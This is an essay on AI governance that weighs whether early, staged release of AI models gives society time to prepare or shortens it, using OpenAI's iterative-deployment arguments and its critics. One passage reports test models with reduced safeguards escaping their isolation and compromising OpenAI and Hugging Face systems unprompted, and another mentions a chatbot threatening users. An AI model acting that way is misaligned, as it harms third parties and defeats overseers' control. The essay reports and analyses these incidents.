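# Does Faster Deployment of AI Prepare Society or Shorten Its Time to Respond?

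## What is being sped up, and what it means to be prepared

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) decide when to release each new system and who can use it. People in AI governance, the study of the rules and institutions that steer the technology, have long disagreed about whether faster release leaves society better or worse prepared for more capable systems. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has defended releasing its systems early and in steps, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Critics of early release think it speeds up the arrival of the systems that people most need time to prepare for.

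Both sides can cite the same release as evidence. Suppose a company releases a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Banks and hospitals learn what such models can do months earlier than they otherwise would have, and some of them start repairing their systems. Criminals get the model on the same day, and rival developers learn that such a model is possible and that customers will pay for it. The release has made the warning come earlier, and it may have done the same to the danger. We can't tell which came forward by more time until we specify exactly what got faster.

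### Three speeds

Talk of AI "moving fast" conflates the growth of capability, the pace of release and the pace of uptake. Capability is what a system can do, whether or not anyone outside its developer can use it. Release is when the developer gives outsiders access to the system. Uptake is how widely and deeply people and organisations use it.

AI capability can grow without the public noticing. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff widely used its Mythos model in the later stages of development, before any release, and that the company estimated a preview version had increased their productivity fourfold on average. Earlier, OpenAI
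had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before releasing GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

A developer can also release a model more widely without making it more capable. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, but held back the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of its largest version. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, counts 264 days until the company published them. Kimi K3, a recent Chinese model, was available over the internet for 11 days before its weights could be downloaded.

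Uptake can lag behind access. A law firm might buy access to a model in January but let its lawyers use it on clients' files only in October. By October, the firm's habits have changed, but the model and the terms of access have not. Commey includes this kind of lag in a mathematical model of release, defining it as the delay between the day the weights are released and the day a given group can use them effectively. Attackers and defenders may have different lags because, even when anyone can download the weights, using them takes computers and skilled people.

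These distinctions matter for policy. A rule that delays a model's public release does not by itself slow research inside the company. A programme that helps hospitals adopt AI increases its use without advancing the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time. Someone can consistently want capabilities to grow more slowly and existing models to be adopted faster.

### Levels of access

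Developers can release an AI system to different degrees. In internal deployment, only the developer's staff use the system, often to build the next one. Restricted deployment adds chosen partners, such as outside testers or security firms. Public deployment opens the system to anyone who signs up, but the model stays on computers the developer controls. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the model's parameters and run it on their own machines.

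The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the scale more finely. Fully closed models, such as Google's Flamingo, are at one end. Next are models that people can use only through an application, such as the image generator Midjourney, followed by models that other software can call through a programming interface (an API) and models that customers can train further on their own data through an API. More open models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, have downloadable weights, and the most open releases also include the training data and code.

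The developer gives up control along the way. *Structured access*, a term that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces to the researcher Toby Shevlane, describes the middle of the scale. The developer keeps the model behind an interface, so it can enforce rules of use, watch for abuse and cut people off. It loses these powers when it releases the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that hosting sites can remove an open-weight model, which stops many casual users, but copies survive elsewhere and the developer cannot make anyone install a fix. Users can also remove the safeguards by training the model further. If a company finds a serious fault, it can withdraw a hosted model the next day, but for an open-weight model it can only publish a warning.

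Developers can't always keep a model at the level of access they chose, too. Meta offered its first Llama model to researchers on request, and within a week somebody had put it online. Open-weight models also catch up with closed ones fairly quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best closed models led the best open-weight ones by less than a year on prominent tests.

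Outsiders can see little of what happens at the internal end of the scale. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that companies use some models internally before releasing them and never release others. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* reports interviews in which 20 participants gave a clear opinion on what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them in-house, and a fifth expected public deployment. The sample is small, but one of the 20 described a practice that would matter a good deal here, in which a company trains a large model, keeps it, and sells smaller models trained to imitate it. People would then learn about the smaller models from public release but would still have to guess what frontier models can do.

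### From development to harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from an AI capability to the damage it causes into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Its running example is spear-phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages tailored to a particular recipient. A developer builds a model that writes well, and the model becomes available. A criminal uses it to write to the staff of an arms manufacturer. One employee falls for the message, and the criminal gets into the company's files (the initial harm). The criminal then sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weak points, and people eventually die (the impact).

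The three speeds affect the early part of this chain. How fast capabilities grow sets the pace of development, how fast AI systems are released sets the pace of diffusion, and how fast people, including criminals, adopt them largely sets the pace of use.

Society can intervene before any of the five steps. Before development and diffusion, it acts on the AI itself, as when a company leaves out a dangerous ability, releases a model in stages, or offers it only through an interface. Bernardi and colleagues call all later intervention *adaptation*, meaning that it reduces the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. This is close to what people ordinarily mean by being prepared. Some adaptation makes the harmful use harder to attempt, as when the arms manufacturer hides its employees' contact details. Some makes the attempt fail, through staff training, warnings on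 suspicious mail, or a rule that nobody opens the most sensitive files without a colleague's approval. Some limits the damage after a break-in, for instance by planting false documents on the server so that the buyer cannot tell which are real.

Bernardi and colleagues argue that limiting diffusion is not enough, because the cost of building a model falls over time. By one estimate, the computing used to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024 some 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3 had needed. Restrictions at the early steps therefore give people time, which helps only if they use it to adapt.

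Adapting is slow because people have to identify and assess a risk, find a response and judge whether it is worthwhile, put it in place, measure the result, and then start again. They also need a shared understanding of the problem, institutions with the staff and money to act, and sometimes agreement between countries. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms became common knowledge. But they can start adapting to a technology before it causes harm, or even before it is released. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, anticipated AI tools that find software flaws and funded work to harden infrastructure against cyberattack before those tools had spread.

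### The arithmetic of preparation

Three quantities are enough to state the whole dispute. Let W be the date on which a danger becomes visible to those who must act, D the date on which it arrives, and R the preparation time, meaning the time society needs to put an adequate defence, rule or habit in place. The response window is D minus W. If preparation starts when the danger becomes visible, society is prepared when

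D − W ≥ R.

Faster release moves W earlier. It may also move D earlier. It may change R too, because people who have used a weaker system may need less time to deal with a stronger one. If W comes w months sooner, D comes d months sooner and R shrinks by r months, society's margin changes by w − d + r.

If a release policy brings the warning 12 months sooner and the danger 18 months sooner, the window between them shrinks by 6 months. The policy then leaves society better prepared only if experience saves more than 6 months of preparation. The table shows this with invented dates, in months from today, for a society that would have been ready exactly on time under slower release.

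| Policy | W | D | Window (D − W) | R | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower release | 24 | 60 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Faster release, experience cuts R by 8 | 12 | 42 | 30 | 28 | 2 months to spare |
| Faster release, experience cuts R by 3 | 12 | 42 | 30 | 33 | 3 months short |

A society can gain margin and still be unprepared. If it was heading for a 10-month shortfall and gains 2 months, it will still be 8 months late.

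W, D and R are all hard to estimate. W depends on who is looking. A developer may see a danger in its own tests long before a legislator hears of it, and a test or forecast can set W without any release. D depends on who would do the harm. Commey argues that withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get a comparable one, so the developer's decision may hardly change D for a spy agency that can steal the weights or train its own model. R covers more than drafting a law. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which concerns AI in robots, separates three delays: before governments can see a disruption, before institutions respond, and before help reaches the people who lose out. The first belongs in W and the other two in R. How far R falls with experience is even harder to estimate. Formal models such as *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) distinguish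 learning by doing, which requires using the technology, from learning by waiting, which requires only time.

Each danger also needs its own calculation, because a single figure for "AI" would hide the differences between them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) ranks risks partly by how much time is left to intervene. It recommends long-term monitoring where effects build up gradually, and safeguards before deployment where a jump in capability could be the problem.

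Other comparisons of speed can look like this one but measure something else. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses the gap of under 100 days between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 to illustrate how governance lags behind development. That gap is a response window only if the newer product brings a danger that the older one revealed. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) compare the interval between consequential changes to AI systems with the time an adequate response takes, and they warn that a shorter interval does not prove that safeguards will fail. Existing restrictions may already cover the change, and a developer can postpone deployment until the response is ready, which makes D, as used here, partly a choice.

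*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) uses arms control to illustrate how large R can be. Armies first used chemical weapons on a large scale in 1915, but a ban on their use came only in 1925 and a comprehensive convention only in 1993. Nuclear weapons were first used in war in 1945, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. The paper conjectures that the window for transformative AI will be shorter than these intervals, while acknowledging that this cannot be confirmed because the period is not yet over.

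### Two older ideas

The worry that warning comes too late to be useful is older than modern AI. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, gave it its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his description of what follows: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". In the arithmetic above, W comes late because effects show only in use, and R grows because firms, workers and investors have by then built around the technology. Early release could therefore lengthen preparation as well as shorten it, if people adopt the technology faster than they learn about its effects. Collingridge's remedy,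 as Genus and Stirling stress, was to make decisions that are easy to reverse, by keeping several options open and preferring small units and low fixed costs. By that standard, a hosted model is a far better experiment than an open-weight one, because its developer can withdraw it.

Later experience has softened the dilemma but not removed it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews several decades of cases and finds that regulators did well where a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, such as through a known pollutant, and where engineers could build layers of precaution into a system, as in civil aviation. Even in these cases, regulation often arrived late but caught up. The article concedes that catching up counts as success only where the damage does not suddenly become irreversible, and it places AI among the diffuse, weakly defined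 technologies whose risks are hard to know and to control.

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had more faith in experience. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, objected to the demand that nobody try anything new without a guarantee against mistakes, arguing that people who make no errors learn nothing. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he contrasted two strategies. *Anticipation* tries to predict and prevent dangers, while *resilience* is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear, and to recover. Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy, because anticipation works better only when people know what will happen, when, how and on what scale, and then act on that knowledge. But he had already conceded in the 1979 letter that relying on resilience alone would overload society's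 capacity to respond, and in the book he accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Missing a deadline by three months may mean only expense and trouble for a society that can recover from the harm, but the delay is decisive if it cannot.

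## The case for releasing AI early and in steps

Wildavsky's claim that people who make no errors learn nothing is also central to the case for releasing AI early. OpenAI has made that case publicly for years, and its documents show how the argument has changed. The argument combines five premises. Someone can accept some and reject others, and they do not all support the same kind of release.

### Why release at all

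Developers cannot foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose system, so a developer that relies on foresight alone will spend effort on dangers that never come and miss some that do. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) observed that most expert predictions in the field had been wrong so far, which made planning "in a vacuum" very difficult. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, a fear that its chief executive, Sam Altman, now calls a "misplaced worry" in *Our principles* (2026). According to OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), the effect of AI on jobs has also been hard to anticipate, partly because AI systems are strong and weak at different things from people.

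People also come to understand a system by using it. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel could not think of another engineering field in which people had made a product safer mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. Aircraft crash less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in Linux are harder to find, mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. The comparison works for failures that society survives, such as a plane crash, which does not stop engineers from building a better airliner. But engineers also test airliners heavily before they carry passengers.

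The third premise is that institutions tend to act on what they can see. OpenAI argued in 2023 that a gradual transition gives the public and policymakers time to experience the benefits and downsides of AI, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. On this argument, release brings the warning date W forward and shortens the preparation time R.

Releasing AI in small steps avoids what OpenAI calls "one shot to get it right" scenarios. If the first powerful system released can already do irreparable damage, nobody gets to learn from its failure. A series of weaker systems lets people make mistakes "while the stakes are relatively low". This works only if each system is similar enough to the next for the lessons to carry over.

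The last premise is about power. If a company keeps its best models to itself, outsiders can't benefit from them or check the company's account of what they can do. Altman describes a choice between a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and one in which that power is decentralised among people. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, add that concentrated power makes societies fragile. This premise would still hold even if a developer could foresee every use of its model.

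### From GPT-2 to societal resilience

OpenAI first tried releasing in steps with a single model, GPT-2, which it published in four sizes during 2019. It released a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. The full version, with 1,558 million, followed on 5 November, as Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported.

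In August OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million version, could still change its plan for the largest version. By November other developers had released larger language models, but OpenAI kept to its stages to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. Partners at Cornell University had asked people how credible they found text from the different versions, on a scale of 10. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full version 6.91. The last step therefore made the text only slightly more convincing, which is useful to know when deciding whether to take that step. But a survey like this needs only samples of text, which a developer can give to a partner without releasing the model to everyone.

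*Planning for AGI and beyond* extended the idea from releasing one model in several sizes to releasing a succession of increasingly capable models. OpenAI again attached conditions. It said it would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the downsides came to outweigh the upsides, and it listed the downsides as empowering malicious actors, disrupting society and the economy, and accelerating an unsafe race. It also wrote that slowing down might be important to give society enough time to adapt, even if the technical problems did not require it. OpenAI therefore included the main objections to early release in its own plan, but it did not say how it would determine that the downsides had come to outweigh the upsides.

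Two years later, OpenAI gave the strategy a theoretical basis in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), which contrasts two views of how AI progresses. In a *discontinuous* world, AI jumps from solving toy problems to changing the world. People can prepare only by practising for that moment, which means treating today's weak systems with far more caution than they seem to need. In a *continuous* world, the first AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI had come to believe that the world is continuous, and wrote that in such a world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It compared the release of ChatGPT to a Rorschach test, because people saw the release as either a setback for safety or a chance to learn, depending on which kind of progress they expected.

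The contrast is useful, but it leaves out a mixed case, in which a model's general ability rises smoothly while a particular danger appears quite suddenly. For example, a model that has always failed at one stage of a cyberattack may begin to succeed at it. OpenAI partly allowed for this. It called lessons from earlier models useful but "not definitive" for later ones, and it expected that some future models might be too risky for general release. It might test such models in controlled settings, limit them to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself.

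OpenAI offered GPT-2 as its example of the old, discontinuous way of thinking. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, Miles Brundage, who had led the company's policy research, objected that GPT-2's gradual release had already followed the philosophy of iterative deployment. He added that many safety experts had welcomed the caution, given what people knew at the time. OpenAI now writes that it "initially" did not release the model. The version quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* lacks that word, which could lead readers to think OpenAI never released GPT-2.

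Brundage's argument fits the facts better. OpenAI released a small version of GPT-2, studied it with partners, and kept the option to stop before releasing the next. Altman now partly agrees. He wrote in 2026 that the worry over GPT-2 led the company to discover iterative deployment, though he still thinks the worry was misplaced. GPT-2 did little harm, but nobody knew that yet in February 2019, so the outcome doesn't settle whether the caution was reasonable at the time. If GPT-2 was an early case of iterative deployment, iterative deployment can include long pauses and a real possibility of stopping.

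By November 2025 OpenAI was distinguishing two schools of thought about AI. The first holds that AI is a "normal technology", so society will have a chance to adapt and ordinary policy should work. The second expects superintelligence to arrive at a speed humanity has not seen before, in which case ordinary regulation will probably fail and governments will have to coordinate closely with developers. OpenAI recommended spreading AI about as capable as the systems of the time everywhere, with little extra regulation. It argued that whichever school was right, the world would need a "resilience ecosystem" like the one that grew up around the internet, which includes security software, standards, monitoring and emergency response teams.

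Altman and Pachocki define AI resilience as the organisations, systems and people that a society could put in place to anticipate, withstand, adapt to and recover from disruption by AI. They compare it to the seat belts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests that made cars broadly beneficial. The comparison can also be used against early release, since people drove for decades before seat belts became standard. Altman's statement of April 2026 describes this resilience as an expansion of iterative deployment, and gives as examples defences that work against any pathogen and the use of AI to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026) goes furthest in revising the early view of OpenAI's founders, who thought that a good outcome depended mainly on solving the technical problem of alignment, meaning getting AI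 systems to do what people intend. The Foundation now considers alignment only one part of the problem.

OpenAI's argument has changed considerably. In 2023 it expected release to give society time to adapt, but in 2026 it was asking governments, companies and its own Foundation to build defences deliberately, because people can use a chatbot for years without anyone preparing for an engineered disease.

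### Sutskever's change of mind

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has also supported gradual release, though he left to start Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which intended to go straight to superintelligence without selling weaker products first. He answered "maybe" when Patel asked in November 2025 whether that was still the plan.

Sutskever saw merit in the original idea of staying out of the market until ready, which lets a company avoid the "rat race" and its difficult trade-offs. But Sutskever gave two reasons for changing course: superintelligence might take a long time to build, and there is value in having the most powerful AI out in the world where people can see its effects. "I now place more importance on AI being deployed incrementally and in advance," Sutskever said, adding that this may feed back into SSI's plans.

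The main reason was that people struggle to imagine future AI. Sutskever thinks this is true even of most people who work on AI, just as young people can talk about being old and frail but cannot really imagine it. Reading an essay about what AI will do doesn't compare with watching an AI do it. Sutskever predicted that as AI becomes visibly powerful, rival companies will cooperate on safety, governments and the public will want to act, and developers will become "much more paranoid".

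Sutskever's idea of superintelligence gives a further reason for gradual release. He pictures a system like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little at first and learns each job by doing it. A developer could not fully test such a system in advance, because much of its eventual knowledge and behavior would come from its deployment.

SSI had no product to defend, so Sutskever's shift is stronger evidence than a similar statement from OpenAI would be. The shift was also smaller than it may sound, because Sutskever said that even the direct route would end in a gradual release, so the open question was what the company should release first. An argument about imagination supports showing people powerful AI, which doesn't require releasing it. A legislator could learn much from an afternoon's demonstration of a model that nobody outside the company can use.

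### What long internal use would hide

Suppose a developer did stay silent, and its staff used a powerful model for a year before anyone else heard of it. Outsiders would not know how capable the model was, how much it was speeding up the company's research, or how it behaved when staff gave it long tasks and powerful tools. They would not see information such as Anthropic's estimate of how much Mythos raised its staff's productivity.

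A model can still harm outsiders before they know it exists. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026) describes an incident during the company's own cybersecurity tests of models with reduced safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, although nobody had told them to target it.

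Delaying release can widen the gap between the models companies have and those the public sees. In June 2026, OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, according to a company announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The Innermost Loop's commentary *Welcome to June 26, 2026* (2026) relayed the observation that such a request does not affect training, so the gap grows. This holds as long as training continues at the same pace, which a developer can choose to change.

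Companies have other ways to inform the public, though, and OpenAI used several in the autumn of 2026. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of OpenAI's cybersecurity scale. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, wrote that Astra also had to pass an alignment evaluation before the company deployed it more widely among its own staff. He added that OpenAI was developing a framework for reporting serious misbehaviour by its models, including in internal use. In November the company let four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) begin work as assessors on its premises, as *Our first phase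 of embedded assessments* describes. Two days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated internal deployment as a separate stage with its own alignment tests and monitoring.

Measures like these can satisfy some of the five premises without a public release. Institutions can act on a credible announcement or an assessor's report. Four assessors will notice things that a developer's staff miss, but they won't discover the uses that a hundred million people would, or give a teacher or a hospital manager experience with the technology. They also spread little knowledge beyond the company, which decides whom to invite unless the law requires otherwise. Lehane conceded that frontier developers still largely set their own rules for managing the gravest risks, and asked Congress for mandatory ones. The deploy-to-learn argument is therefore very strong against secret internal use but weaker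 against restricted deployment with honest disclosure.

### Release, then wait

If AI is released so that people can learn from it, they need time to learn. Scott Alexander raised this objection within weeks of *Planning for AGI and beyond*, in a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten titled *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He argued that a company that believed its own argument would release one system, wait until society had fully adapted and alignment researchers had learned all they could from it, and only then release the next. OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and had GPT-4 on the way. Alexander wrote that nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of them.

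OpenAI's later statements lend some support to this. Three years after ChatGPT's release, the company called the gap between what AI could do and how most people used it "immense". If people are still learning what last year's models can do, they are adapting more slowly than OpenAI releases new ones.

Alexander also gave the best replies he could think of on the company's behalf. The first is that researchers learn more from advanced systems than from primitive ones, so a careful developer with a two-year lead should save it until dangerous systems are near and use it for safety work then. The second is that if researchers find the clever methods now, later progress will depend on building bigger computers, which is slow and hard to hide, whereas leaving those methods undiscovered could allow a sudden jump later. The third is that faster progress might bring an alarming but limited accident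 years before the truly dangerous systems, instead of months before.

Alexander doubted all three replies. Competitors had matched OpenAI's language and image models within months, so there was little sign of a lead to save. Alignment researchers told him that existing systems already gave them as much work as they could handle. Each reply also depends on companies and governments behaving well later, under more pressure than they face now. According to a summary in AInauten's *I worked at OpenAI* (2026), Brundage has since argued in the Guardian that longer cycles do not automatically make a company lose the race.

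A better reply starts from OpenAI's premise about small steps. Suppose a developer trains continuously, its capability grows by an amount g each month, and people need L months to draw the lessons from a release. When a new model comes out, the newest one that people have finished learning from is at least L months old. The developer is then stepping beyond its evidence by at least

g × L.

Suppose L, the time people take to understand a new model, is nine months. If a company releases its best model every three months or every nine, the step from the last model people understand to the new one is nine months of progress. If it releases every 18 months, the step is 18 months of progress, because its models keep improving in private. Delaying release without slowing development therefore doesn't make the step smaller, and waiting more than L months between releases makes it larger.

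This answers only half of Alexander's objection, which was to full-speed research as well as quick releases. If training slows too, g falls, and so does the size of the step. Someone who thinks that the largest safe step is six months' growth at today's rate, and that learning takes nine months, should want capability to grow a third more slowly. At today's rate, no release schedule could keep steps that small and leave nine months between them. Altman and Pachocki accept the principle, since they want an international body that can slow frontier development so that resilience, safety and alignment can keep pace.

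Waiting until society has "fully adapted" is also too strict a condition. Societies are still adapting to the car, so a company that waited for full adaptation would never release anything again. The premises require only that people learn what they need for the next step. They also don't support releasing models at intervals much shorter than L. Researchers who are already busy will take longer to study each model if three arrive at once, which will increase L.

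### How long the interval should be

OpenAI's principles of 2023, 2025 and April 2026 do not specify how long to wait between releases. The right interval depends on who has to learn from each release. A developer can find common kinds of abuse in its own logs within days or weeks. Outside researchers need months, and GPT-2's release in three-month stages gave them roughly that long. Schools, courts and legislatures take longer. The OpenAI Foundation writes that resilience to fire took millennia to develop and resilience to electricity took decades, while resilience to AI is developing within years.

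The premises therefore justify a gap of some months between models that bring no new kind of danger, because the developer and outside researchers do most of the learning. A model that brings a new danger has to wait until the slowest necessary defence is ready, which may take months for a software repair, or years for a law or a stock of medical countermeasures. During a wait of years, the developer can offer the model to defenders and then to hosted users before anyone considers releasing its weights. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. That would be enough time for some of the developer's own tests, but for very little learning by anyone else.

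A condition is a better trigger for release than a date, since people may learn nothing while they wait. OpenAI set a condition for GPT-2, which was that it would look at what its partners and the people misusing the model had done before it released the largest version. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed something similar in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), where developers would demonstrate sufficient safeguards before moving past each new threshold of capability. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), commenting on that post, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Whether he is right depends on who sets the thresholds and who judges the safeguards.

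All this assumes that releasing a model does not itself make capability grow faster. OpenAI's August 2026 newsletter gives a reason to doubt that. It describes a "flywheel" in which broad access brings in users and revenue, the revenue pays for computing power and research, and these produce more capable AI. If the flywheel works as described, an early release increases g, and people have less time to learn from each model before the next one arrives.

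## The case that early release uses up the time to prepare

OpenAI presents its flywheel as a benefit of release, but many researchers who fear an AI catastrophe see it as the main drawback. They think an impressive product makes the danger date D come sooner even if the product harms nobody.

In a 2023 Astral Codex Ten post criticising OpenAI's plans, Scott Alexander set out the critics' view that fun chatbots "burn timeline", meaning that they use up the time left to prepare for dangerous AI. A defender of OpenAI could reply that early chatbots did very little harm, unlike global warming, where every half degree does some damage, so a developer could build them freely and become careful once a dangerous system was near. Alexander imagined an environmental group that plans to have solar power ready by 2045. An oil company then invents a fuel that will put the major cities under water by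 2031. Even if the company sincerely promises to change course before the danger arrives, the group has already lost the years it was counting on.

### From a popular product to an earlier danger

When people pay for a new AI product, investors see that a market exists. They put money into the company and its rivals, and large firms that had treated similar research as a side project make it a priority. The money pays for chips and salaries, and more engineers and students choose AI over other fields. With more people running more experiments on more hardware, the field finds improvements sooner. Ideas also spread between companies, so a dangerous system may eventually come from a developer that had nothing to do with the original product.

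Any step in this chain can fail. Money that investors move from one AI company to another does not increase total investment in AI. New staff may work on billing or customer service rather than research. When chips are scarce, extra spending may raise their price before it increases the supply. To estimate how far a release moved D, we would need to know how much of the money was new, how much of it funded research that leads to dangerous systems, and how much it sped up that research.

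A popular product also draws people into safety research and gives them better systems to study, but extra people can't always make up for lost years. *A note about differential technological development* treats serial time as a critical resource, because some work has to happen in sequence. In its example, AGI is 26 years away and somebody's research brings it two years closer. If the longest chain of dependent steps in alignment research takes 25 years, nobody will finish it in time, however many people join. New recruits can shorten the preparation time R, but not below the length of that chain. The note therefore rejects the common argument that research advancing both capability and alignment must be good overall because it does more for alignment.

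### What followed ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, and they could not recall a consumer internet application that had grown faster in 20 years. Microsoft announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI that month and launched its Bing chatbot in February. Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, the day before Microsoft's launch. Google had already trained strong language models, including LaMDA and PaLM, so ChatGPT first made it more willing to release what it had. Any effect on capability had to come later, through spending and hiring.

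Forecasters also began to expect superintelligence sooner. According to Alexander, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected it around 2043 when they were asked in 2022, but by February 2023 they expected it in 2031. By those forecasts, the time alignment researchers had left fell from about 20 years to eight. Alexander thought the forecasters had overreacted.

The research group AI Impacts found a similar shift in its surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022 the respondents gave this an even chance of happening by 2060, about the same answer as in 2016. In autumn 2023 the date was 2047. When AI Impacts asked instead about the full automation of every occupation, the date moved from 2164 to 2116. The two questions concern nearly the same outcome, so the 69-year gap between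 the 2023 answers suggests that neither date is very reliable. The shift between surveys is better evidence, because the group used very similar methods each time.

The shift in survey forecasts still does not measure how far ChatGPT moved D. A researcher who tries a good chatbot may learn that the technology was already further along than she had thought. Her forecast then changes although the danger is no closer, and the release has brought the warning date W forward, as its defenders hoped. Another researcher may change her forecast because she expects the new money to speed up the field, and that part of the shift supports the critics. The surveys do not separate these two reasons. By the autumn of 2023 the respondents had also seen GPT-4, so ChatGPT cannot account for the whole shift.

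### How far one release can move the date

Within months of ChatGPT's release, two people tried to quantify its effect. The occasion was *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023), in which Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, defended his work there on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people rate a model's answers, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT, so if ChatGPT brought the danger closer, research meant to make AI safer was partly responsible.

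Christiano argued that researchers need to try basic solutions before they can make progress on harder problems, and that building a system teaches them more about how it fails than reasoning about it does. More ambitious methods also use many of the same parts as the basic ones. He was confident that someone else would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. He guessed that his involvement sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI a few days closer.

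Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT alone had led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, at a time when most people had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought OpenAI could have had much the same success by training the model on examples of good conversations instead. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users, Habryka took it as evidence for his view, because outsiders had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. Another commenter blamed careless training, and Habryka admitted that this was plausible.

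Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing about investment. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including large companies' internal spending, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of that size. If progress rose in proportion to spending, 5% more for a year would add 2.6 weeks of progress. Christiano guessed that a one-year increase would bring AGI forward by less than a week, and that the release as a whole had brought it forward by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the new money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending and should count three to five times as much.

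Habryka worried even more about the number of competitors. He considered Microsoft and Google less careful than the laboratories then in the lead, and expected regulation to be harder once both were racing. Another commenter thought their involvement could make regulation easier, because large companies often support rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

Both men acknowledged that these are guesses, but we can roughly check them against the release dates. Christiano expected the public to discover how good language models were by the time GPT-4 came out, if not before. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If the same excitement would otherwise have begun then, ChatGPT brought it forward by at most 15 weeks, which is close to the top of Habryka's range.

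This check covers only one product, though, and the same company also released GPT-4 early. If no laboratory had released a chatbot for several years, investors would have had much less reason to spend, and D might have moved by much more than four months. A company that assesses each release separately can honestly conclude every time that the release hardly matters, even if the policy of releasing early takes away a year or more of the time to prepare.

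### Saving a lead for later

Some defenders of speed accept that it uses up time but argue that they will get the time back when it matters most. In this race argument, Alexander suggests that careful developers should go at full speed and save a two-year lead until dangerous systems are near. They can use the lead only once, by slowing down until the others catch up. Using it in 2023 would have given safety researchers two extra years to learn how to stop chatbots from saying offensive things, whereas if the developers wait five or ten years, researchers can spend that time on systems that might be able to design weapons.

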